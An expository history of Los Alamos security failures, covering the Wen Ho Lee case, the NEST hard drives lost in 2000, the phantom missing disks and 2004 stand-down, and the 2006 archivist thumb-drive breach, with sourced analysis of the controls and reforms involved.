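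By then Lee had lost his job. On 6 March the New York Times reported, without naming a suspect, that China had used secrets stolen from an American laboratory to make smaller warheads. The following day FBI agents questioned Lee aggressively, and one reminded him that the government had electrocuted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were convicted of conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Reno and Freeh later called the implied threat inappropriate. Los Alamos dismissed Lee on 8 March, citing a failure to safeguard classified material and contacts with people from a sensitive country, and his name appeared in the press that day. The FBI had noted in an internal memo in January that the Energy Department wanted to fire him but might not have grounds. Investigators did not find the list of copied files until later in March.

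In September 1999 the FBI started a new, wider inquiry into how China had obtained the W88 data, without saying publicly that Lee was apparently no longer a suspect. The New York Times acknowledged faults in its coverage a year later.

### Fifty-nine counts and solitary confinement

FBI agents arrested Lee on 10 December 1999. Prosecutors had already ruled out the most serious espionage charge, and the indictment did not accuse him of giving anything to anyone. According to the Congressional Record (2000), 39 of its 59 counts alleged that he had mishandled Restricted Data in breach of the Atomic Energy Act, ten that he had unlawfully obtained defence information, and ten that he had deliberately kept it.

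The Atomic Energy Act counts required proof that Lee meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The prosecution argued mainly that he injured the country by depriving it of exclusive control over its secrets. Reno and Freeh said they could prove every count, and pointed to his secrecy, the deleted files and his interest in jobs abroad. These facts are good evidence that he knew he was breaking the rules, but much weaker evidence that he meant to harm the country, since a man hoping to help his career or protect his own work would also have hidden what he was doing. Judge James Parker, who heard the bail application, noted that the government had no direct evidence of intent.

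Parker nevertheless refused bail on 30 December, because seven tapes were missing and Lee had not explained how he had destroyed them. Lee spent 278 days in custody, alone in a cell at the Santa Fe County jail. His immediate family could visit for an hour a week, with an FBI agent listening. Guards put him in leg irons, handcuffs and a waist chain whenever he left the cell. They did this even when he exercised, until his lawyers got that rule changed in July 2000. The government said it had to stop him from sending signals about the tapes, and argued that even "Uncle Wen says hello" might be a coded message.

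Officials defended the conditions, saying they followed the jail's normal rules for segregated prisoners, with an added ban on unmonitored communication. Reno and Freeh added that Lee had met with his lawyers on more than 90 days, for up to six hours a day, in a secure room built for the purpose. A sheriff who visited Lee in March 2000 reported that Lee had no complaints about the staff.

A more basic weakness in the argument for isolating Lee was that the government never sought electronic surveillance of him while he was free from March to December 1999, even though it had known about the tapes since June at the latest. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered this incompatible with the claim that a single greeting could endanger the country, and Reno and Freeh did not answer the point in their statement. The Attorney General also did not formally authorise the special restrictions until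 13 January 2000, more than a month after they began.

### The plea, the apology and the settlement

The prosecution weakened in August 2000. Robert Messemer, the lead FBI agent, had testified in December that Lee told a colleague he wanted to borrow a computer to download a résumé. Messemer now admitted that Lee had talked only of downloading some files. He also admitted overstating the evidence about Lee's letters to possible employers abroad. The résumé error had made a vague request look like a lie, and Judge Parker had cited the supposed deception when he refused bail. On 24 August, after defence experts had disputed the value of the files, Parker ordered Lee's release, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

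Parker had also ruled that the defence could use classified details of the codes to challenge the government's claims. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, prosecutors may offer unclassified substitutes for secret evidence, but the judge must find them adequate. If he does not, prosecutors must appeal, disclose the secrets or drop charges. One defence lawyer had promised prosecutors a "long, slow death march" through this procedure.

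On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. He was sentenced to time served and agreed to three weeks of questioning under oath, another lie-detector test and a year of cooperation. Parker told him, "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee, for the unfair manner you were held", according to *Nuclear Scientist Set Free After Plea in Secrets Case*, a newspaper report of the hearing. Parker said the executive branch had misled him about bail and that its top decision-makers had "embarrassed our entire nation". The next day President Clinton called the affair "quite troubling", while Reno expressed no regret, Salon's *No apologies* (2000) reported.

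Parker apologized for Lee's detention but did not clear him. In The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000), a transcript of the judge's remarks, Parker also tells Lee that he has admitted a serious crime and deserved punishment for it. Lee admitted the mishandling, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

It is less certain whether the government could have got the same result without jailing him. The Nation's *No Defense* suggested that his lawyers might have accepted a single count before the indictment. On the morning of his arrest, they offered to have him take a lie-detector test to show that he had not mishandled the tapes or given them to anyone. The Senate committee thought the final agreement was only marginally better than that offer. Reno and Freeh replied that Lee had never offered a full account that they could verify. The plea did give the government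 more, including a conviction and Lee's disclosure that he had made extra copies. But the government could have kept negotiating, or even prosecuted him, without holding him in solitary confinement for months.

Lee also sued the Energy Department, the Justice Department and the FBI under the Privacy Act for leaking information about him to the press. The case ended in June 2006 with a settlement of about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000 towards his legal costs and related taxes without admitting wrongdoing. Five news organisations, which were not defendants, contributed $750,000 so that their reporters would not have to identify their sources.

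### Whether ethnicity drove the case

Lee was born in Taiwan and became a US citizen in 1974. His lawyers argued that investigators had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese. Their most important witness was Robert Vrooman, the head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos until 1998. He swore that the department had ignored white employees with similar backgrounds and foreign contacts. Asian American organisations took up the complaint, and some urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the weapons laboratories. In August 2000, the presidents of the US national academies of science, engineering and medicine wrote to Reno to protest against the government's treatment of Lee.

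Senator Arlen Specter, who led the Senate review, rejected the charge of profiling. He observed that Vrooman had no documents to support it, had himself identified Lee as a possible suspect, and had faced discipline for leaving Lee's access in place. These are fair reasons to treat Vrooman's testimony with caution. Specter also argued that the administrative inquiry had listed several white employees and recommended investigating them too. But the FBI did not investigate the others on the list until 1999. Vrooman was wrong about whom the inquiry named, though his account of the FBI's investigation was much closer to the truth.

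Bellows's team also found no racial bias. It argued in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* that Lee became the sole suspect because investigators had wrongly excluded other people and places, and because he was already under suspicion when they began. His name appears in the Energy Department's records of the case in June 1995, before the inquiry started. This explanation fits the evidence well, and it is more credible because the team was so critical of every agency involved, including its own department. In April 2001 the Energy Department's Inspector General reported finding no support for claims of unfair treatment based on national origin in the security processes it had reviewed.

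Ethnicity did enter the government's reasoning. In its 1997 case for surveillance, the FBI stated that Chinese intelligence concentrated on recruiting ethnic Chinese abroad, and an agent's sworn statement supporting the 1999 search of Lee's home said that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targeted them. Specter distinguished sharply between saying that China approaches such people and saying that they are more likely to spy. In practice the first claim leads towards the second, because if China makes most of its approaches to one group, an investigator will consider each member a more likely recruit, even if members of that group are no more willing to spy than anyone else.

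The record therefore shows that officials used a generalisation about Chinese Americans to strengthen a thin case against Lee, but not that they chose him because he was Chinese American. Parker had ordered the government to give him a large volume of documents on whether it had prosecuted Lee selectively, which might have settled that question. The plea agreement came shortly before the documents were due, so they never came before a court.

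## The two hard drives missing from Los Alamos in 2000

In the spring of 2000, while Wen Ho Lee was in jail awaiting trial, two hard drives containing nuclear weapon data disappeared from a vault in X Division, where he had worked. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which was responsible for finding and disabling a terrorist's nuclear bomb or a stolen weapon. Staff noticed the loss on 7 May, took more than three weeks to report it, and found both drives behind a photocopier on 16 June. The FBI never established who had moved them.

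### Reference data for an unknown bomb

NEST, created in 1974, gives the FBI technical help with nuclear threats. Its members are scientists and engineers with other jobs at the weapons laboratories and related sites, and some are always on call. A team sent to a suspicious object cannot know whether it will find a homemade device or a weapon from an American or foreign arsenal, so it needs data on all of them. Members carried the data on removable hard drives that fitted their laptops.

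John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, described the drives' contents in general terms at a hearing on 14 June, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Security Failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000). He said they held the technical information a team would need if it knew only a device's weight and appearance, but he refused to say in public whether someone could work backwards from the data to a warhead design. Baker and Hamilton wrote that in the wrong hands the data could help an enemy design and develop a nuclear weapon.

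The team carried the drives in a black case the size of a weekend bag, along with its other tools. The case had a lock, but the key hung on the wall of the vault. The drives had no password and their data was not encrypted, so anyone with a compatible computer could have read or copied it.

### Three weeks without a report

Nobody can say exactly when the drives disappeared. The last full inventory of the team's equipment took place in January, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000). One team member said he had checked the kit on 7 April. Another remembered checking it on 27 April and finding nothing missing, but was not certain he had touched the drives. Neither made a written record. FBI investigators identified 28 March as the likely date, according to Orr's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000).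 If they were right, both April checks missed the loss, and the January inventory is the last firm evidence that the drives were in place.

As a wildfire approached Los Alamos on the evening of Sunday 7 May, two team members got permission to enter the evacuated laboratory and move the kit, so that the team could still respond to an emergency. At about 11 p.m. they found that the drives were gone. They put duplicate drives in the kit, locked the vault and took the kit to another secure site. They had called the emergency centre before going in, but did not call back to report the loss.

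The laboratory stayed closed for two weeks. When staff began to return on 22 May, the team searched for the drives but still told no one in management. Laboratory rules required a report to two senior managers within eight hours. Some employees later told Baker and Hamilton that the drives were not "missing" until 30 May, when the team established that nobody had taken them to an exercise at another laboratory, which would mean the report was on time. Laboratory managers rejected this argument, and the department's manual supports them because it requires an immediate report of any loss or potential compromise.

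Browne testified that he heard on the evening of 31 May, although his later written statement and Baker and Hamilton both give 1 June. He had the department notified at once, but the news was then delayed in Washington. A classified fax reached the department's operations centre at 5.18 p.m. on 1 June, and the person on duty apparently did not realise what it meant. Senior officials read it the next morning and called the FBI around midday.

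Over the following days the laboratory searched every vault and office, most of them several times, and interviewed 200 people in 72 hours. Investigators from the department and the FBI arrived on 6 June, and the FBI took sole charge a week later. On 16 June the drives turned up behind the copier, inside X Division's secure area but outside the vault. Browne told GCN in *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) that searchers had gone through that part of the laboratory thoroughly. Someone may have put the drives there after the search began, or the searchers may have overlooked two such small objects.

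### Who could enter the vault

About 8,000 people had badges that admitted them to the building that housed the vault, about 1,300 could enter the restricted area that contained X Division, and 83 were on the vault's access list. Of those 83, 26 knew the code to the vault door and could go in alone.

The guards had to switch off an alarm before anyone could open the vault in the morning. For the rest of the day, a custodian sat at the vault and turned away anyone she did not recognise as authorised. When she went to lunch, a colleague sometimes took over. If nobody did, she locked the door with a keypad code of about five digits. The alarm stayed off, which the department's rules allowed for up to two hours. Browne told the committee that anyone entering in her absence had to identify themselves to the guards, but his head of security corrected him.

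The custodian kept a record of visitors who needed an escort, but not of the 26 people who could enter the vault without one and were therefore best placed to remove the drives. The keypad did not register whose code had opened the door, and staff could take the drives out of the vault without signing for them.

At a July hearing, Representative Fred Upton said congressional investigators had found that roughly half of the 26 people with that access, including the custodian, were not in NEST and had no need to know what was on the drives (House Commerce Committee, *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories*, 2000). The rules required the laboratory to change the combination whenever the list of authorised people changed, but it had last done so in 1996, so former members of the group could still have known it.

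Controls were just as loose when the kit left Los Alamos for exercises, three or four times a year. Team members checked the contents themselves on the way out and back, with no independent count. Browne knew of nothing that would have stopped a team member from copying a drive and returning it to the case.

Little of this broke the department's rules, except for the unchanged combination and the late report. Inspectors had given Los Alamos the top security rating in December 1999. *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne* (2000), the director's written evidence to the July hearing, counts 19 departmental inspections since 1994 that covered vaults. They produced two findings, neither about who could enter the vaults. The inspectors were testing whether the laboratory met the minimum requirements, which included almost nothing about recording entries or removals.

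### The end of item-by-item accounting

The department had once kept much closer track of its secrets. In 1988 it required a number on every Secret document, a record of each transfer and regular inventories. GAO officials told the July hearing how these minimum requirements had since changed for papers kept in protected areas:

| Control | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Regular inventory | Every three years; dropped in 1992 | Every six months; yearly from 1995; dropped in 1998 |
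| Unique number on each item | Dropped in 1992 | Dropped in 1998 |
| Receipt for transfers within a site | Dropped in 1992 | Dropped in 1998 |
| Permission needed to make a copy | Dropped in 1992 | Dropped in 1998 |
| Sign-out sheet | Never required | Never required |

The changes began with a 1990 National Security Council assessment meant to give government agencies and their contractors a single set of security rules. The end of the Cold War added pressure to cut costs. GAO asked why the department had dropped the controls on Secret material and received a one-page memorandum that gave no reason.

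Los Alamos alone had about six million classified items, and Browne estimated that listing all its Secret Restricted Data again would cost at least $60 million, plus $25 million a year to keep the list current. The old system had not worked well. GAO's *Accountability for Livermore's Secret Documents* described about 108 groups at Lawrence Livermore using a variety of record systems, and a GAO official told the July hearing that more than 10,000 documents there had been missing.

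The Department of Energy's oversight office nevertheless thought the savings had made classified documents harder to track. In *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000), a review the Energy Secretary ordered after the loss, its inspectors wrote that sites could no longer tell whether a document was missing, who had last had it or whether someone had destroyed it. They found the same gap at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The directors of all three weapons laboratories had asked the department in March 1999 to restore accounting for Secret and Top Secret weapon data, partly because counterintelligence staff could not work out who had seen a particular design. The department still had not done so when the drives disappeared.

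The old rules probably would not have saved the drives. Representative Tom Bliley, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, argued that they would neither have prevented the loss nor made the investigation much easier, because people who mean to evade paperwork usually can. The timing supports him, since the team had counted its equipment in January and the old rules required a count only every three years. Receipts might have helped if one colleague had simply lent the drives to another and both had forgotten. Browne wrote that without a record of transfers, everybody owns an item in a shared vault "and therefore nobody does", and he thought this confusion might have contributed to the loss.

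### Many secrets in one small object

Officials had classified the drives as Secret Restricted Data because no single item on them was more sensitive than that. Government rules then required no more protection for a collection of secrets than for the most sensitive item in it. The department's inspectors noted that its orders treated a hard drive like a single document, although one drive could hold as much as thousands of documents.

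A compendium is more dangerous than the same facts in separate files because it is much easier to steal. To collect data on a dozen weapons from ordinary files, a spy would have to find the right papers in several safes or vaults and have a plausible reason to see each one, and colleagues might notice any of those visits. With the NEST drives, a spy could steal the whole collection at once, or copy it in one session and leave the originals in place. A compendium also undermines need-to-know restrictions, because a person who needs one fact from the drive gets all the others.

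A complete description of a weapon is also worth much more to a foreign designer than the dimensions of one component, which may be of little use without the rest. The inspectors therefore wanted the level of protection to depend on how much data a device held, how complete the data were and how useful they would be to an adversary. General Eugene Habiger, the department's security chief, told Congress that the usual handling of Secret data was wrong for "encyclopedic databases".

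The obvious remedy was to classify such collections as Top Secret. In 1994, the Energy and Defense Departments began discussing tighter controls on the most sensitive weapon data they shared. A draft report for the Energy Secretary recommended them in 1996, but the Energy Department made no formal proposal until December 1999, and the Pentagon resisted it. A Top Secret classification would not have achieved much by itself, because the Energy Department had dropped most of its special controls on Top Secret material in 1998. A GAO official said the drives might still have gone missing even with the higher classification. It might have made more difference at Los Alamos, which had voluntarily kept some of those controls.

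The team needed all the data at hand in the field, so splitting it up would have defeated its purpose. Baker and Hamilton suggested encrypting the drives, or sending data to deployed teams over secure communications so that nobody had to carry it. Encryption was the simpler protection against theft, because a thief could not have read the data without the key.

### What Baker and Hamilton found

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked Baker and Hamilton for a review on 13 June, three days before the drives turned up. They interviewed dozens of people, sent out a questionnaire, read earlier studies and visited Los Alamos and Sandia. To avoid interfering with the FBI, they did not interview anyone investigators had identified as possibly involved. Their report, published in September, is therefore good evidence about how the laboratory worked but not about what happened to the drives. Baker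 and Hamilton did not know whether someone had lost, misplaced or stolen the drives, or whether the drives had been behind the copier all along.

The reviewers' clearest finding was that nobody knew who was in charge of NEST's security. Some department officials who oversaw the team thought the laboratory was responsible, while laboratory managers thought the department was, especially after Richardson appointed Habiger as "security czar" in 1999. Security staff at Los Alamos regarded the team as a special programme outside their normal supervision. The University of California was responsible under its contract, but the former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories told the reviewers he was unaware of this.

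Baker and Hamilton concluded that the post of security czar had made things worse, because Habiger set policy and controlled budgets but did not manage the people who handled the secrets. Everyone else could treat security as Habiger's job. The two men wanted responsibility to run from the head of the newly created NNSA through the managers to each employee.

They also recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy on security violations that Richardson had introduced after the Lee case, though they did not object to prosecuting crimes. They argued that an employee who notices a loss has to choose between reporting it and trying to put it right quietly. If an honest mistake can lead to dismissal or prison, the employee is more tempted to keep quiet, and managers lose the early warning that would let them find the item or limit the damage.

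At two meetings with employees on 8 August, one said that the department's Albuquerque office had encouraged staff to report more violations a few years earlier, but that officials "started coming after us" after reports rose. Another said that anyone who wanted the truth about the drives should offer an amnesty with a reasonable administrative penalty. Some of their colleagues had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers.

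These accounts show that staff were afraid by August, after two months of FBI interviews, but not that fear kept the two team members silent on 7 May. Baker and Hamilton never asked them. The fire, or the hope that the drives were at another laboratory, could also explain the delay. The wider argument about fear and reporting does not depend on this case, however. Browne, who had himself set a goal of zero violations, wrote that a "climate of fear" defeats self-reporting. Los Alamos recorded about 40 security incidents a year, most of them reported by the employees involved. He said he would be suspicious of a much lower number.

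### The case for more discipline

Many members of Congress thought people at the laboratories had too little fear of punishment. Representative Curt Weldon said at the June hearing that somebody should lose their job. General Habiger answered "Fire him" when another member asked what would happen to a military commander who mislaid his battle plans.

Representative John Dingell, a Democrat who had investigated the department for decades, argued that the missing drives reflected the laboratory's culture even more than the Lee case did, because several people had stayed silent knowing that this broke the rules. He said nobody had been disciplined for the weak computer security exposed a year earlier, so staff had no reason to expect discipline now. He and five other Democrats on the Commerce Committee asked Richardson to end the University of California's contract, arguing that contractors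 change only when failure has consequences for them.

Dingell was right that failing to report the loss was worse than the loss itself. He was wrong to suggest that Los Alamos never punished anyone, since Browne had dismissed three employees and suspended four for serious security breaches since late 1997. Browne said that losing a secret did not necessarily lead to severe discipline if the person reported it promptly. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the hearings suggested, because a laboratory can punish concealment heavily and honest mistakes lightly, which gives staff a reason to report. Zero tolerance weakens that incentive, because an employee who expects the same penalty either way gains nothing by reporting.

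### The end of the criminal inquiry

The FBI planned lie-detector tests for the 83 people on the vault's list, Orr reported in *Los Alamos stumbles again on security* (2000). Investigators lifted fingerprints from the drives' wrappings, and prosecutors convened a grand jury, according to News On 6's *No Espionage Evidence at Los Alamos* (2000). Richardson told the Senate on 21 June that the inquiry had focused on a handful of X Division employees who had given conflicting statements, News On 6 reported. By July, Representative Bart Stupak was saying that the FBI and the department suspected sloppy handling and a possible cover-up rather than espionage.

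The FBI closed the case in January 2001 without finding out who had moved the drives. Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001) reported that the bureau had found no evidence of outside involvement or harm to national security. That makes espionage less likely but does not rule it out. Browne had agreed at the June hearing that nobody could tell whether someone had copied the drives. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* was more hopeful that forensic tests might show whether they had been copied, but even clear evidence of copying would not have identified who had the copy.

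The University of California had put six managers on leave in June 2000. It later disciplined some employees but fired none, according to CBS News' *Los Alamos Scientists Disciplined*, and would not name them or disclose their penalties. In the week the FBI inquiry ended, the university also won three-year extensions of its contracts for Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, worth more than $2 billion. The new terms let the department withhold some or all of the university's fee for poor security.

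### Encryption, logs and bar codes

Richardson ordered new controls on 19 June 2000, three days after the drives turned up. Laboratories had to record everyone who entered or left a classified vault, encrypt certain high-capacity media, and inventory computer media that held collections of weapon data. Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* also reported that each vault needed either constant staffing or an alarm. At Los Alamos, Browne ordered readers that would check people's badges and hand shapes, and cut the number of people with access to X Division's restricted area from about 1,300 to 600.

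The laboratory also put bar codes on some 65,000 portable storage devices within weeks. This restored accounting for the items that could do the most damage if even one were lost, and it cost much less than listing six million items. Stupak objected that staff could use the codes to count the devices but not to see who had each one, as his local public library could with its books.

None of these measures would stop an authorised person who was determined to steal. The department's inspectors pointed out that such a person could still make unauthorised copies, even of items on an inventory, and suggested requiring two people to be present when anyone handled high-capacity media. Browne wrote that stricter rules for NEST might not have prevented the loss, but would have made a violation easier to detect. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (August 2001) found that the laboratories had implemented the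 department's access and need-to-know rules, but that the rules could still let people see secrets they did not need.

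## Missing disks, a laboratory shutdown and stolen files, 2003–2009

After two hard drives vanished in 2000, Los Alamos put bar codes on its portable storage devices so that staff could count them. Between December 2003 and July 2004 the laboratory reported missing disks three times. After the third report it stopped almost all its work, and investigators later concluded that the two missing disks had never existed. In 2006 police found classified files that had left the laboratory without its inventories detecting the removal.

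### Thirteen missing disks

In December 2003 Los Alamos said it had lost track of ten disks marked as classified. Officials thought someone had destroyed them as planned without recording it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. They believed most of the disks held budget and personnel information. The University of California, which still ran the laboratory, stopped the use of classified disks while it retrained staff.

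Another disk turned out to be missing in May 2004. The Los Angeles Times article *Classified Disk Is Missing at Arms Lab* reported that it too had been due for destruction. Earlier that month, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had announced a plan to replace computers that used removable disks.

On 7 July 2004 an inventory in the weapons physics directorate showed that four disks were missing. Nature (2005) reported that staff soon found two of them in another building, where someone had improperly moved them. Staff could not find the other two.

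Theft seemed possible because the disks were stored so poorly. The safe stood in a hallway near a soft drink machine, out of sight of its custodian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*. Eleven employees had the combination, and all denied taking the disks. About 200 people could enter the building and walk up to the safe. The laboratory indicated that the disks contained information for an upcoming test.

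### The stand-down

Pete Nanos, a retired vice admiral, had become director of Los Alamos in 2003. On 14 July, a week after the disks were reported missing, a laser partially blinded a student. Nanos halted all work with removable classified media the next day and nearly all other work at the laboratory on 16 July. Only activities that he and NNSA considered critical continued.

He defended the decision in March 2005 at a hearing transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). He said the two incidents had followed a rise in safety and security problems, and that both seemed to show disregard for basic rules. He had treated earlier losses of media as honest mistakes, but thought this one was a problem of behaviour.

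On 23 July the Energy Department extended part of the stand-down to all its sites. Each had to stop using accountable removable media, the kind subject to inventory, until it had counted them and confirmed they were secure. Nearly all the sites resumed within six weeks. They reported spending $13.2 million on the exercise, including $4.7 million at Lawrence Livermore, according to GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

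Los Alamos took much longer to resume work. Managers divided its work into 384 activities and ranked them by the harm that an accident or security breach could do. The 341 low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, all resumed by 18 August. The 25 moderate-risk activities resumed by mid-December. Most of the 18 high-risk activities, which included work with plutonium and removable classified media, resumed between October and February. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began. Reviewers had found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that they could fix afterwards.

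Nobody knows exactly what the stand-down cost, because Los Alamos did not record how employees spent their time. The laboratory estimated $121 million and NNSA estimated $370 million. According to GAO, the estimates differed because the laboratory stopped counting staff costs for work that had resumed, while NNSA counted a unit's full staff costs until all of its work had restarted. GAO judged the laboratory's estimate too low, and including support costs would have raised it to about $155 million. NNSA described its own figure as an upper limit, so the true cost probably lies between the two.

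The government reimbursed the university for most of this, although NNSA disputed $14.3 million. The shutdown also delayed the weapons programme. Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September, even though the supercomputers were running and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore could use them. An X-ray facility for studying mock weapons as they implode fell six months behind schedule. The laboratory also cancelled a course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom then went into the field without the training. Almost all the affected programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers.

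### How a disk can go missing without existing

A bar code label should be entered in the inventory database only when it is attached to a disk. In this case, the custodian of the classified material issued a batch of labels in advance and immediately entered them all, as though each were already on a disk.

Nature reported that NNSA's investigation found a group had received 12 labels but needed only ten. But John Horne, one of the scientists involved, told the Associated Press that he had received eight labels for a classified conference in 2003, used six and shredded the rest. Both accounts leave two unused labels. According to Nanos, the employee who received them did not realise that the labels themselves had to be tracked, and destroyed the spare ones without telling the custodian. As a result, the database listed two disks that did not exist.

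The annual inventory in April 2004 should have exposed the mistake, but two employees signed a sheet indicating that the disks were there without doing the count, and managers confirmed that the inventory was complete. When a real count took place in July, both disks had, according to the records, been in place three months earlier. Investigators therefore looked for a recent loss when they should have been checking the previous year's paperwork. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory later said it might have solved the mystery quickly without the false sheet.

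GAO wrote that the employees had falsified the records to cover up the error. This is doubtful, because they signed the sheet before anyone had reported the disks missing. They may just have skipped a tedious job, which was still serious because an inventory is useful only if someone has looked at the items on it.

By contrast, the disks that went missing in December and May probably existed until someone destroyed them. Whether a disk was destroyed or never existed, the database lists an item that is not in the safe, and a count can reveal the discrepancy but not its cause.

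In mid-August, the press reported that the July disks might never have existed. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico compared the episode to a false positive in a medical test, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). NNSA published its conclusion on 28 January 2005. Some uncertainty remains because Horne could not prove that he had shredded the labels, but the university, the FBI and the department investigated separately and reached the same conclusion.

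Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, told Congress the essential problem was that "it took us several months to realize what happened". He was also worried that the security failings had surprised his own staff at the site, who had known about the laboratory's safety problems. NNSA withheld $5.8 million of the university's potential $8.7 million performance fee, which Nanos called the largest such cut in the department's history.

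### Anger among the staff

Los Alamos suspended four employees without pay over the disks and dismissed three, including Todd Kauppila, a team leader who had chaired the conference. He told the Associated Press that he had never handled the disks or the labels, and that one reason given for firing him was that he had not returned from holiday quickly enough. He and Horne said that they and their colleagues had traced and reported the error themselves. They complained that a shortage of bar code scanners forced many employees to read the numbers by eye and type them in. Horne called the system "a catastrophe". A laboratory spokesman replied that the punishments had followed due process and were based on the facts.

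Nanos had made matters worse by blaming the scientists before he knew what had happened. He warned them about "cowboys" who thought the rules did not apply to them, and wrote in the laboratory's newsletter, "I don't care how many people I have to fire to make it stop." Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist with 32 years at Los Alamos, challenged this view in an opinion article, *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004). Holian's figures showed that the laboratory's rate of injury and illness since 2000 was lower than that of comparable department laboratories and even the chemical company DuPont. He added that Sandia and the department's Albuquerque office had also lost track of classified media in the previous year without being accused of having a cowboy culture.

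The comparison with Sandia is a good argument against treating Los Alamos as uniquely careless. The injury figures are less relevant, because people who handle explosives carefully can still keep a poor inventory, and Holian acknowledged that the evidence on security was only anecdotal. NNSA's manager at the site, who had arrived in April 2004, thought its safety culture was much less rigorous than that of other department facilities.

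Many employees no longer trusted the director. When 59 per cent of the laboratory's subscribers to Physics Today did not receive the issue containing Holian's article, most people assumed that someone had deliberately withheld it, according to Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005). The laboratory denied this and said it was investigating. Holian decided to retire, and other staff asked about retiring too.

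The threats could also discourage people from reporting losses, as Baker and Hamilton had warned in 2000. Betty Gunther, a union official who had worked at Los Alamos for 22 years, told the Los Angeles Times that missing items were usually found, but that employees often kept quiet about them because they feared their managers and the press.

Nanos had good reason to stop work with removable media in July, since nobody could rule out a theft and the laboratory needed a reliable count. Stopping everything else is harder to justify. That decision depended on the safety record, and NNSA's site manager had already discussed a series of smaller stand-downs at individual facilities. Reviewers found thousands of problems, which shows that the laboratory needed a thorough review, but not that it had to suspend low-risk work to carry one out.

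### Media libraries and diskless computers

The main security reform after the stand-down was to centralize control of the disks. Before July 2004, about 4,500 employees had direct access to accountable media, which the laboratory kept in 733 rooms. By March 2005 it had moved the media to 20 central libraries with 14 smaller branches, run by about 40 full-time custodians. A scientist who needed a disk had to complete training, check it out and return it. The custodians worked for the security division, so they no longer depended on the goodwill of the scientists whose disks they counted. They counted the disks daily at first, but NNSA later allowed weekly counts.

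Los Alamos also destroyed many disks. It held more than 80,000 items in 2003 and about 20,000 by March 2005. Nanos hoped to have fewer than 2,000 by late 2006.

The department expected its longer-term plan, a move to "diskless" computing, to take five years. On an ordinary classified computer, a scientist might keep work on a removable hard drive and lock it in a safe at night. A diskless workstation has no such drive. Its files stay on a central server, and the user should be unable to copy them onto a portable device.

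These changes dealt well with the failures of 2003 and 2004. With fewer disks and full-time custodians, a stray label was less likely to go unnoticed for a year, and frequent counts meant that any loss would be discovered soon after it happened. Diskless computers had no disks to lock in a safe. But authorised users could still see secrets on their screens, and many could print them. The reform also made the classified network more important, because data that had been spread over thousands of disks was now in one system. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) still called for better protection of that network. Diskless computing could prevent copying only if the laboratory had closed every port to which users could connect their own devices.

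### The archivist's thumb drive

On 17 October 2006, police on a drug call found classified papers in a mobile home in Los Alamos. The home belonged to a woman who had worked for a laboratory subcontractor, scanning old classified documents for an electronic archive. In a follow-up search, investigators found images of apparently classified documents on a thumb drive, according to *DOE secretary scolds lab on security issues* (Snodgrass, 2006). eWeek reported that investigators recovered three drives.

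The archivist had a clearance and needed access to the documents for her job. She took some of them out on paper and copied others from a classified computer to a thumb drive through a USB port. The Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, investigated at the Energy Secretary's request and reported in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Friedman) that the laboratory had left ports on classified computers enabled and the racks that held the machines unlocked. Because a thumb drive fits in a pocket, only a search on her way out was likely to stop her once she had made the copies, and no search did.

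The new libraries did not help, because they controlled only the media that Los Alamos had issued. The archivist's thumb drive had no bar code, so custodians could have counted every disk in every library that evening and found nothing wrong. The laboratory learned of the loss only because of an unrelated police call.

Beyond the problem with one port, Friedman found that security policies in several important areas did not exist, or that staff applied them inconsistently or ignored them, the Associated Press' *Security has major flaws* reported. Computer safeguards were not working as intended, and neither the laboratory nor federal officials had monitored them adequately. He considered this "especially troubling" because the government had spent tens of millions of dollars to improve security at Los Alamos, according to Government Executive's *Nuke Lab's Security 'Seriously Flawed'* (2006).

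How much harm the archivist did is disputed. On 3 November Los Alamos National Laboratory (2006) stated that most of the material was 20 to 30 years old and classified at the lowest levels, and that none of it was marked Top Secret or contained the most sensitive weapons information. A day earlier, *Inside Briefing Summary Indicates LANL Security Breach Very Serious* (2006), from the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, had suggested that the breach might be the worst in the laboratory's history, but it relied on a leaked summary by an unknown author. The laboratory had better evidence but also an interest in playing the matter down, and "most" allows for some more sensitive documents. Old weapon data can also still help a country trying to build its first bomb.

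This case was more serious than the missing disks of 2003 and 2004 because classified documents had certainly left the laboratory and been kept in a home that other people could enter. There was no proof that an adversary obtained them. The archivist said she had taken the work home to catch up, and prosecutors did not charge her with espionage. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2007 and received probation.

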